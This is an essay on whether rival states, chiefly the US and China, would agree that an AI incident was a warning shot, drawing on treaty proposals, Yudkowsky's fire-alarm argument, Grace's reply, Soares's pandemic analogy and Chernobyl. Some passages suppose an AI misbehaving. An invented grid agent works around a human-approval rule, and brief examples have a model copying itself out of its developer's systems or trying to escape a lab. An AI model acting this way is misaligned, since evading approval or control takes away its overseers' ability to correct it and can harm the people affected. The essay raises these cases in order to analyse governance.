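# Would rival states recognize and agree on an AI warning shot?

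## What a warning shot is and what agreeing on one would involve

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an incident serious enough to reveal a larger future danger, but not so serious that it prevents a response. The larger danger may be that people use very capable AI systems to do harm on a huge scale, or it may be loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Many people who want international limits on advanced AI doubt that argument alone will persuade governments to accept them, and hope that a warning shot would. Most of the attention is on the United States and China, which lead the field and treat each other as rivals. For an incident to lead them to act together, both must see it as a warning of roughly the same danger.

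The term "warning shot" covers at least three kinds of event. In the first, an AI system, or a person using one, does actual harm, such as killing people or shutting down a hospital. The usual comparison is Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986. The second is a near miss, which does little harm but shows that serious harm was close, as when engineers catch a model copying itself out of its developer's computers. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a near miss, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. The third is a demonstration of capability, which shows only what a system can do. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is arguably an example. It drew 100 million users in two months, and a year after the release, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain signed a non-binding declaration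 on AI.

An outside government can check some kinds of warning shot more easily than others. Actual harm leaves victims and damage, often in several countries. The evidence for a near miss may exist only in the records of the company that stopped it, so a rival has to take that company's word or ask for the records. Others can sometimes repeat a demonstration, but a government that watches one may well decide it wants the same capability.

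### Why plans for AI agreements rely on one

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. They hold that neither the United States nor China can currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to the confidential internals of its models. They argue that better summits will not change either position but a crisis might, because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would normally block them and makes inaction look worse. They call this route second-best and stress that the opportunity would be brief.

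The two governments are now in dialogue, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI incidents. Verified limits would be a much larger step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows how far such limits might go. The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little below the scale of many near-frontier models of 2025, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any large collection of chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities, at first with inspectors physically present. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding more demanding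 steps as the will grows.

They think leaders who understood the risk would act on it, and they do not say that an incident must supply the political will. They argue against waiting, since nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. But their plan still has this gap, and so do other proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, also lists substantial political will as a requirement for verification, although it adds that good verification could help bring agreements about. The most common suggestion is that a shock would supply the will. Intermediate arrangements may need less of it. An article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on security policy, describes a scenario in which the two powers keep competing while each accepts limited monitoring to get early warning about the other. It calls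 this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities.

Some plans go further and make the incident a trigger, a condition written into a plan or agreement that moves the parties to its next stage. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on "red lines" whose breach would activate prepared protocols, and to adopt domestic emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions. Incidents can also affect how an agreement ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which looks at how such limits might end, includes the absence of AI-related incidents among the conditions it rates. It also cites the exit clause of START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, which let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it judged for itself that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. One party's judgment is enough for leaving a treaty, but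 a trigger meant to move two rivals forward together requires both to agree that its condition has been met.

Most treaty proposals avoid the problem by counting something instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of them, describes one that would reserve models above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and ban everything above 2.5 × 10^25. Two governments can argue about where to set such a number, and about whether the other side is cheating, but they will at least mean the same thing by it. "A serious loss-of-control incident" has no such unit. (How one might define it beforehand is a question for the proposals on triggers.)

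### The six questions

Agreement that a warning shot has happened is really agreement on several separate matters, and two governments can reach it on some of them and fail on the rest. Six questions cover the ground:

1. Did anyone detect the incident?
2. Did those who knew about it disclose it?
3. What caused it?
4. Who was responsible?
5. What did it show about the future?
6. Did the rivals know that they agreed?

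The third and fourth are easy to confuse. Causal attribution is a finding on whether an incident was caused by an AI system acting without instruction, a person misusing the system, or an ordinary fault. Attribution of responsibility is a finding on which person, company or state must answer for the incident. For example, a court can know which valve failed in an accident and still take years to decide who should pay.

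An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the power fails one evening in Thailand and Malaysia, leaving eleven million people without electricity until morning. Both grid operators buy control software from the same firm in Singapore. The firm maintains that software with an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, and the agent runs on a model from an American company. Within days, engineers find that the agent sent the commands that opened the circuit breakers.

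Nobody disagrees on the first question, since a blackout on that scale is hard to miss. The two sides already disagree on the second. The American company gives officials in Washington the agent's full records in the first week, while officials in Beijing receive a twelve-page summary a month later. The Americans say they disclosed the incident, but the Chinese object that the summary was only a version of it.

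Everyone accepts that the commands came from the agent, but they disagree about the cause. The American investigators conclude that the agent had been told to clear a backlog of faults, found that a restart would clear them, and worked around a rule that required a human to approve restarts. That would be a small loss of control. Chinese investigators, who have seen only the summary, think it at least as likely that an intruder hijacked the agent, and they note that American intelligence agencies would know how to do this. A third group, engineers in Singapore, says that somebody set the permissions wrongly and that the word "agent" makes an ordinary software fault sound exotic.

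Suppose the Chinese investigators get the full records and come to accept the American view of the cause. The two governments can still disagree about who is responsible without disputing any of the facts. Beijing can blame the company that built the model and the government that let the company sell it, while Washington can blame the firm that put an agent in charge of a grid.

The fifth question matters most for any treaty, and better records help least in answering it. One government may infer that agents which evade approval rules today will evade more important rules when they are more capable, so training should slow down. The other may infer only that grid operators should keep agents away from breakers. Each response is reasonable if one accepts its premise, but only the first supports limits on AI development. Some evidence suggests that people rarely infer a general danger from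 a particular harm. A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, cites a study in which sceptics of AI risk would have raised their estimate of that risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The sceptics were considering a hypothetical, and people who had lived through such incidents might change their estimates more.

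Even if both governments privately conclude that the blackout was a loss of control and a sign of worse to come, each may say something blander in public, the Americans to protect an industry and the Chinese to avoid endorsing an American account. The answer to the sixth question would then be no. The governments would lack common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lacking it can be enough to keep people from acting on a danger they all see.

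The blackout and the answers given for it are invented for illustration. The case sections apply the same six questions to real events, including Chernobyl, two disputed disease outbreaks, cyberattacks, and the AI incidents of 2026.

### What has to be in place for an incident to count

Agreement on the facts would still leave the matter of whether anything follows. Past disasters suggest five conditions that help a shock to end in an international agreement:

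- an institution already exists that has technical expertise and the standing to convene states;
- the evidence of what caused the event is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- governments' political incentives favour cooperation over competition;
- somebody has a workable solution ready.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania frightened many people and changed American regulation, but the harm stayed within the United States and no treaty followed. Ozone depletion did lead to a treaty. Chemists had warned since 1974 that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, but industry held off regulation for a decade. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme had a legal framework ready. The manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes, the Reagan administration came to favour a strong treaty, and states signed the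 Montreal Protocol in 1987.

This way of thinking draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, who wanted to explain why governments ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. In his account, they act only when people see the problem as undeniable, experts have worked out a feasible policy, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. This opens a "policy window", usually a short one, and a policy gets through only if advocates with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", push for it. A warning shot mainly makes the problem undeniable. It may also shift the political mood, but it doesn't supply a feasible treaty.

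The five conditions are somewhat tentative. They come from a handful of famous cases, they overlap, and nobody has tested them on a larger set of disasters chosen without regard to how they turned out. Wilkinson and colleagues arrived at a similar list from partly different cases, which is mildly reassuring. Their list is stricter in one respect, because it requires harm that falls equally on all the major powers. The 2008 financial crisis did this when credit froze in every large economy at once and no government could treat the damage as a rival's misfortune. The invented blackout meets the looser condition because it crosses a border, but it fails the stricter one because neither Washington nor Beijing lost power.

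A different set of tests concerns whether the event itself would turn people against further AI development. It should be sudden, vivid and early enough to matter. It also has to be unexpected, since people have no reason to think again after an event they had already taken into account. This is a problem for cyberattacks on power grids. Hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and this made little lasting impression outside the security profession. Next, people have to attribute the event to AI. Finally, it has to provoke a backlash against AI development, and many plausible incidents would instead increase demand for AI. A military success achieved with AI would make other armed forces want more of it, and a grid operator attacked by AI agents may respond by buying AI agents for defence.

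Both lists mention attribution but mean different things by it. The first requires clear evidence of cause, while the second requires only a widespread belief that AI was to blame, whether or not that belief is true. The second standard may be realistic within one country, since movements have grown from misread events before. It looks much less realistic between rivals. A government that suspects its rival of benefiting from the story has good reason to examine the evidence closely, and a mistaken belief is unlikely to survive that scrutiny.

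Aligned politics may be the hardest condition of all for AI, and there is a formal argument that a shared fright would not supply it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly a system that can do most human mental work. Let *V* be the value of the system, *S* the share of that value left for whoever comes second, *π* the probability that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a global catastrophe if it is not, and *I* the investment. The leader and the follower can then expect

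leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A catastrophe would strike both states whoever caused it, so the catastrophe term is the same in both lines and cancels when a state compares them to decide whether to lead. Leading becomes worthwhile once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), a threshold that does not depend on *D*. So if an incident convinced both governments that a catastrophe would be ten times worse than they had supposed, each would be just as ready to race. An incident that lowered their estimate of *π* would help a little, since halving *π* doubles the threshold, but a doubling hardly matters if the prize is thousands of times the investment.

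The problem gets worse if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. When the second state gets nothing (*S* = 0), the advantage of leading gains an extra term, *D* multiplied by the difference between the two safety probabilities, so a state that fears a catastrophe more has more reason to hurry. If the loss from a catastrophe is a hundred times the investment and the difference is ten percentage points, a state would rather deploy first even if the system were worth nothing.

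The result depends heavily on its assumptions, above all that each state's only choice is when to deploy. A verified agreement, which the treaty plans aim to provide, would change the game by giving each side reason to believe that the other was also holding back. But the model suggests that the fifth question has a second part, about whose systems the incident showed to be unsafe. After the blackout, officials in Beijing might decide that American companies are reckless, while officials in Washington decide that a Chinese company would have hidden the records. Both sides would then be more afraid of the technology and more eager to deploy it first.

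## The argument that advanced AI has no fire alarm

People may fail to act on a clear sign of danger if each is waiting to see how the others react. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known statement of this worry in the AI debate. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) introduced the essay by quoting its conclusion that people who wait for a clear sign will at best act too late to help much.

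A fire alarm in his sense is a signal that makes it common knowledge that a danger is real, so that people can act on it without looking foolish. This is different from a warning shot. The short explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. Its example of a fire alarm is a system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after.

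A warning shot could also work as a fire alarm, but only if those who saw it knew that everyone else had drawn the same lesson. Whether they would know this is the last of the six questions. Yudkowsky argues that, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), nothing will give people this knowledge until AGI itself is running.

### The smoke-filled room

His account of what alarms do rests on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire, piped what looked like smoke into the room through a vent, and watched whether anyone reported it. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and others sat in groups of three where everyone was a real subject.

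*Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, gives the results. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two passive confederates. When three real subjects sat together, somebody reported it in 38% of the groups (three out of eight, according to a textbook from the American college CNM). The 38% is worse than it looks because it counts groups, while the other figures count people. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but luck is a poor explanation for a gap that wide.

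Psychologists usually give two reasons why people in a group often fail to respond to signs of an emergency. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person hopes someone else will act. The other, which Yudkowsky relies on, is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is uneasy but tries to look calm while checking the others' reactions, and so sees only people who look calm.

He then notes that he cannot remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding that there was a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence of one, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when they hear an alarm. If they hesitated because they thought a fire unlikely, they should hesitate more when they hear an alarm. He infers that they are afraid of looking foolish and mistake this fear for doubt about the fire. An alarm removes the fear because everyone hears it and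 knows that everyone else does too.

### Why experts and milestones would not raise the alarm

Yudkowsky disagreed with researchers who wanted to put off AI safety work until AGI was closer. They were in effect waiting for an alarm, and he spends much of the essay arguing that none of the likely candidates would work as one.

The first candidate for a fire alarm is expert judgment. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky accepts that these stories are hand-picked and that many people who said "fifty years" were right. He takes "fifty years" to mean roughly "I don't see how to do it", a state of mind that feels the same whether the event is two years away or fifty. Wright and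 Fermi were at the front of their fields, whereas most physicists in 1942 did not know about Fermi's project and would have gone on thinking a reactor was remote while one was running at the University of Chicago. A rival government is usually in the same position as those physicists.

Work at the frontier of AI always feels hard because companies pay their best people to do what is barely possible, so researchers won't be warned by their own work becoming easier. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. By then, the people at the frontier had moved on to harder problems.

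He also suspected that many confident forecasts were not based on any model. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, and he asked them for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said that systems would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best score was then 50 or 60%. Within months there was a result of about 70%, which did not disprove the prediction but was probably closer to the threshold than the researcher had expected.

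Yudkowsky took another example from a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every *task*, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that people were producing estimates they had no means of making. This may be a little unfair. Readers of his essay pointed out that the first group had already estimated when several particular occupations would be automated, and may have given a late date for all occupations to stay consistent. Even so, the 77-year difference suggests that the researchers had no settled view.

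The remaining candidate for a fire alarm is an impressive result, and the essay's most useful point about agreement concerns these results. The first impressive task that a machine manages will tend to be one that people had thought was harder than it was. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned at least as much about chess as about AI, because chess turned out not to need general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, was different because its methods were more general. But anyone could argue in public that Go had merely been easier than expected, and nobody could prove them wrong. He argues that such signs are always open to dispute.

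Later history fits this argument fairly well. AI systems have since met most of the tests that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close, including chess, Go, making art and driving cars, but *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* observes that no general agreement followed. The explainer's own example came true in 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, and people went on disagreeing about AGI much as before.

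The essay got one sign wrong. Some scientists had said they would believe AGI was near when a system seemed clever in conversation. Yudkowsky dismissed this, arguing that such a system would already be AGI. One reader later asked whether ChatGPT was therefore AGI. Hardly anyone thought so in 2022, so a sign he expected only once AGI existed had appeared some time before it. ChatGPT alarmed many people, though not everyone and not all at once.

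Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky discusses accidents under what he calls the law of continued failure. Suppose a country lets people use a nine-digit number, stored as plain text, as the password for all their bank accounts, and thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers. Yudkowsky would not expect the country to fix the problem, because a country able to respond well to the theft would not have set up such a system. On this view, a government may learn from a disaster what it did wrong, but it does not become more competent. This argument is separate from the one about embarrassment, and it would still apply if everybody agreed on what had happened.

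### Grace's reply: real alarms do not work like that

Katja Grace, who ran the survey with the two different dates, wrote *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) in reply to the essay. She agrees with about half of it and has no firm view on whether AI will get a fire alarm. She objects that hardly anything, including fire, gets a fire alarm in the essay's sense, and that people still respond to dangers without one.

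Grace starts with literal fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, and left readily once a person in a vest told them to. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently been reluctant to leave their meals. These are anecdotes, and Grace is unsure how far to trust the usual explanation of the Woolworths deaths. But they pose a problem for Yudkowsky's account. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one cannot be sure that others think it sensible to leave, so the alarm cannot easily make that common knowledge.

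Grace suggests several other things that a fire alarm may do. She guesses that it mostly helps by alerting people who have had little sign of the fire yet, such as those who are asleep. The noise may also be unpleasant enough to drive out people who aren't afraid. The alarm may give a worried person something to point to other than their own nerves, as a reading from a medical device does for a hypochondriac. In dormitories and schools, an authority has also said in advance that people must leave when the alarm rings, and she thinks this is a big part of why they do. Whoever wrote that rule did so before there was any fire, so writing it did not make them look frightened. A person can get some of the same effect by announcing beforehand that they will leave if the alarm sounds.

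She also questions what the experiment shows. Yudkowsky's reading assumes that the students suspected a fire and hid their fear. But those who stayed put told the experimenters they had decided the smoke was something harmless: steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or in two cases a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that calm company changes how people interpret what they see. In their earlier study, people responded more slowly to an emergency when they knew that others were aware of it too, even though the others could not see what they did. Embarrassment does not explain that result well. The groups may also have been reasonable, since three people who all doubt that there is a fire have more evidence than one, and the smoke was in fact harmless.

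I would not expect this disagreement to matter much inside a burning building, but — 

between governments — it could matter a good deal. If a rival's calm merely makes officials reluctant to speak up, then a joint statement might free them to act. If the calm persuades them that nothing is wrong, they need better evidence first.

Grace describes a gradual escalation rather than a single alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next less awkward. She thinks society came to worry about climate change, the ozone layer and genetic engineering in roughly this way, with no single moment when concern became respectable. Even Hiroshima did not produce an immediate and obvious response, since Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. She grants that the process is probably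 biased towards inaction, but would correct for that bias rather than wait for an alarm.

One part of her account is less encouraging for rival states. In a large crowd, those who have left and those who have stayed may form camps that resent each other. The worried camp can then grow more easily, because its members support one another and care little about the other camp's mockery. This division might help a movement grow within one country, but two governments that already distrust each other could end up on opposite sides of the question for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

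### Soares's argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, took up the question of disasters in 2022. The COVID-19 pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. States still dispute its origin, but it showed what a new virus could do. One obvious precaution was to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous or more transmissible to study them. Soares had been telling people since early 2021 to treat restricting this research as a practice run for AI. More than a year later, he thought they had achieved almost nothing.

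He reasoned that the virus research should be easier to restrict than AI. Few researchers do it, governments often pay for it, and no large industry depends on it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. If governments could not agree to restrict the virus research after a pandemic, he saw little reason to expect them to restrict AI after a warning shot. He saw some merit in the reply that sympathetic advisers would be more senior by the next crisis, but thought anyone relying on it should explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

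Critics replied that the pandemic was one case, and that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one because different people with different incentives are in charge of each. For example, governments largely fixed the "Y2K" date bug before the year 2000, and the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Some critics also doubted that anyone had tested the claim properly. Soares's supporters listed few campaigns, and at least one person who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found the government quite easy to influence. But Congress dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill, apparently because few people were pressing for it.

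The counterexamples vary in strength. Bans are easier to agree on when states have little use for what they are banning. Chemical weapons had lost most of their value between major armies, and industry had substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was harder, and is probably the best counterexample to Soares's argument. But the United States and the Soviet Union were mainly stopping other countries from getting weapons the two already had. By analogy, the United States and China might find it fairly easy to agree to keep dangerous AI from third parties, but much harder to agree to limits on themselves.

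Soares also seems to have been too pessimistic about whether a government would ever act. In May 2025, about five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and an end to American funding of such work in China. But this was one country's decision, based partly on a belief about the virus's origin that China rejects, and it falls short of the international coordination Soares was asking about.

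### Alarm among developers in 2026

Another reply to Soares was that a warning shot might prompt AI companies to act even if it did not prompt governments to. Something like this began to happen in 2026, when employees of AI companies voiced their alarm in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve their own successors. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

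According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". ETV Bharat, another Indian news outlet, reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that even when AGI was nearly complete, the heads of prominent AI groups would still be writing articles about the folly of worrying. Instead, two of the most prominent were publicly calling for restraint. He allowed that the signs might become blatant enough, very late, for people to talk openly about AGI being near, and he expected disagreement to continue even then, as it has. That allowance makes the essay difficult to refute, but anyone who took it at its word in 2017 would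 have been surprised by the events of September 2026.

What happened looks more like Grace's escalation. Some people spoke early and put up with the ridicule, then employees and executives joined them, and each new voice made it easier for the next person to speak. Once Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei, each knew that the other had said it, and so did everyone else in the industry. It is less clear whether each believed that the other meant it. A company can praise restraint in general while hoping that its competitors will be the ones to show it, and it gives up much less by promising to admit evaluators than by promising to train more slowly.

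Each of Amodei's three steps is also harder than the last. One company can take the first step alone. The second requires competitors to trust one another, but they mostly share a legal system, and their staff know each other. The third requires trust between governments that have neither a common legal system nor such personal ties. American executives' alarm does not show that officials in Beijing were alarmed too, or that they believed the executives were sincere. To outsiders, a call by the leading companies to slow down can look like an attempt to preserve their lead.

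So the events of 2026 count against Yudkowsky's claim about individuals, but states still face a different form of the agreement problem, and it may be worse for them. A student who leaves the smoky room alone risks some embarrassment but gets away from the fire. A state that stops developing AI alone may not escape the danger, because its rival can still build the dangerous system, and it may also lose its lead. Officials could feel no embarrassment about their fears and still refuse to stop first. They would need to know that the other side saw the danger and have good reason to think it would stop too.

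Some of what makes fire alarms work is also missing between states. No authority can make both Washington and Beijing respond to an alarm, as a university can order students out of a dormitory. The two governments could still commit in advance to a trigger. Grace's remark about rules written at a desk applies here, since they could agree at a quiet moment, when neither would look frightened or seem to be accepting blame for a particular accident. But they would later have to agree that the trigger had been met.

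## Chernobyl: a contested accident that still produced treaties

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, a conference in Vienna adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl as evidence that disasters produce international rules more often than foresight does. But the superpowers quarrelled publicly over how bad the accident was, and the explanation that experts accepted that summer turned out to be seriously incomplete. Agreement on the treaties was still possible, partly because they required very little of the states that signed them.

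### How the accident became known

At first the Soviet authorities said nothing in public. They evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April without telling the rest of the country why. On the morning of 28 April, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant on the Swedish coast, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant, but high readings at other stations in Sweden and Finland, along with winds from the south-east, suggested that the source was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. That evening, Soviet television news reported in a few sentences that there had been an accident at Chernobyl, that one reactor had been damaged, and that the government had set up a commission.

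Soviet silence had worked after an earlier nuclear accident. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak complex in the Urals and contaminated a large area, but the fallout came down inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not admit to the explosion until 1989. The fallout from Chernobyl reached countries that had their own instruments and scientists, and they could trace it to its source without Soviet help. Swedish laboratories found caesium-134, which forms when caesium sits in a reactor for months and absorbs neutrons. A bomb explodes too quickly to make much of it, so the Swedes could soon rule out a weapons test. Within days, satellite pictures showed the wrecked building.

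### Rival accounts of the damage

For the next two weeks outsiders had little information, and many overestimated the death toll. The American news agency UPI reported about 2,000 deaths, citing one source in Kiev. A few days later the *New York Post* ran a front-page story about 15,000 bodies in a mass grave. The Soviet government said two people had died, which Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, called "frankly preposterous".

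On the evening the Soviet Union first admitted the accident, its state news agency, TASS, also published a list of mishaps at American plants, including Three Mile Island. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not address the country about the disaster until 14 May, when he said nine people had died so far and accused Western governments and media of using the accident for an anti-Soviet campaign built on lies.

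The Soviet figures for early deaths were close to the truth. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry body's summary, counts two deaths on the night of the accident and 28 more from radiation sickness within a few weeks. Western suspicion of the Soviet count was understandable, since the government had hidden the accident for two days.

Deaths from cancer are much harder to estimate, and here the Soviet side briefly gave the higher figure. At a review meeting in Vienna in August, Soviet experts estimated that radioactive caesium in food would give the 75 million people of the European Soviet Union a combined dose of 2 million person-sieverts over 70 years. At the rate then in use, one fatal cancer for every 100 person-sieverts, this comes to about 20,000 deaths. According to the IAEA's *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl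 Accident* (1986), many of the other experts thought the dose too high. The estimate used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and more realistic ones could reduce it to about a tenth.

Throughout this quarrel, both sides were asking for much the same treaty. On 5 May the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, criticized Moscow's silence and called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. In his speech on 14 May, Gorbachev proposed an international system of prompt warning. Both superpowers belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Its head, Hans Blix, had visited Moscow between the Tokyo meeting and Gorbachev's speech, and the Soviet government had agreed to give the agency information. On 21 May the IAEA's governing board decided to hold the review meeting and asked government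 experts to draft two conventions urgently.

### An agreed cause that later changed

More than 500 experts from 62 countries attended the review meeting from 25 to 29 August. The chemist Valery Legasov and his Soviet colleagues explained that the accident had happened during a test. The staff were testing whether a turbine, still spinning after its steam supply stopped, could power the plant's pumps until the diesel generators started. They let the reactor's power fall too low, withdrew most of the control rods to raise it again, and switched off some safety systems. They then began the test at about 6% of full power.

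The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that was unstable in that state. Its cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going, so when the water turned to steam, the reaction sped up and made more steam. Other effects outweighed this one at high power, but not below about 20% of full power. Soviet experts calculated that the reactor reached 100 times its normal full power within four seconds.

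In the week after the meeting, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, wrote the summary report now known as INSAG-1. INSAG-1 mentions the unstable design but attributes the accident mainly to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules". It also warns that a report written so fast was unlikely to be right in every detail.

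The group's revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), known as INSAG-7, put much more weight on the reactor's design, and above all on a flaw that the Soviet experts had not mentioned in Vienna. Below the neutron-absorbing part of each control rod hung a length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. If the operators then ordered an emergency shutdown, the graphite moved down and displaced this water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before it slowed. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely. INSAG thought the attempt to shut the reactor down had probably been the final step in destroying it, but doubted that anyone would ever know for certain.

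Soviet engineers had discovered the flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief engineering organization told the other plants it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses in the design, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it.

Some of the alleged violations also turned out not to be violations. In 1986 the Soviet experts said the rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, but there was no such rule. The staff also had permission to disable the emergency cooling system. INSAG still judged the staff harshly, especially for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power level.

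INSAG-7 includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission that casts doubt on whether the first account was an honest mistake. Investigators had found some of the design defects by about the beginning of June 1986 and had reported them to the government's inquiry, but the Soviet papers for the Vienna meeting left them out. The commission also noted that engineers changed the control rods and other parts of the reactor after the accident, which did not fit the official account that the staff alone had caused it.

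Foreign experts had their own reasons to accept the Soviet account. Western nuclear spokesmen needed to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they stressed how different the RBMK was from Western reactors but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. INSAG later admitted that its members had found the explanation plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives. Rivals may therefore agree on an explanation only because it suits them both.

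The revision did not end the argument either. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, went to prison for his part in the accident. After INSAG-7 appeared, he argued in Nuclear Engineering International that a high flow of cooling water had not helped make the reactor unstable, as he had already told the IAEA in a 1987 letter.

Experts drafted the treaties without waiting for any of this. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions* (1987), an overview in the IAEA's bulletin, reports that experts from 62 countries drafted both texts within five weeks and finished by mid-August. John Gittus, a British delegate to the review meeting, records in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting* that Blix said in the opening speech that schemes for notification and emergency response already existed and would go forward for adoption in September. The drafters had therefore finished before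 the Soviet experts presented even their first, incomplete explanation. They could do so without knowing what part the control rods had played, because the treaties dealt with the failure to warn neighbouring governments, which all of those governments already understood.

### What the conventions required

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), an unofficial copy of the treaty, limits the duty to warn to accidents that meet two conditions. The accident must have released radioactive material or be likely to, and the release must have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". If so, the state where it happened must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected, and tell them what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply the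 information it has on the release, the weather, its own radiation measurements and its steps to protect people. This includes the "assumed or established" cause, so a government that hasn't established the cause can report its best guess.

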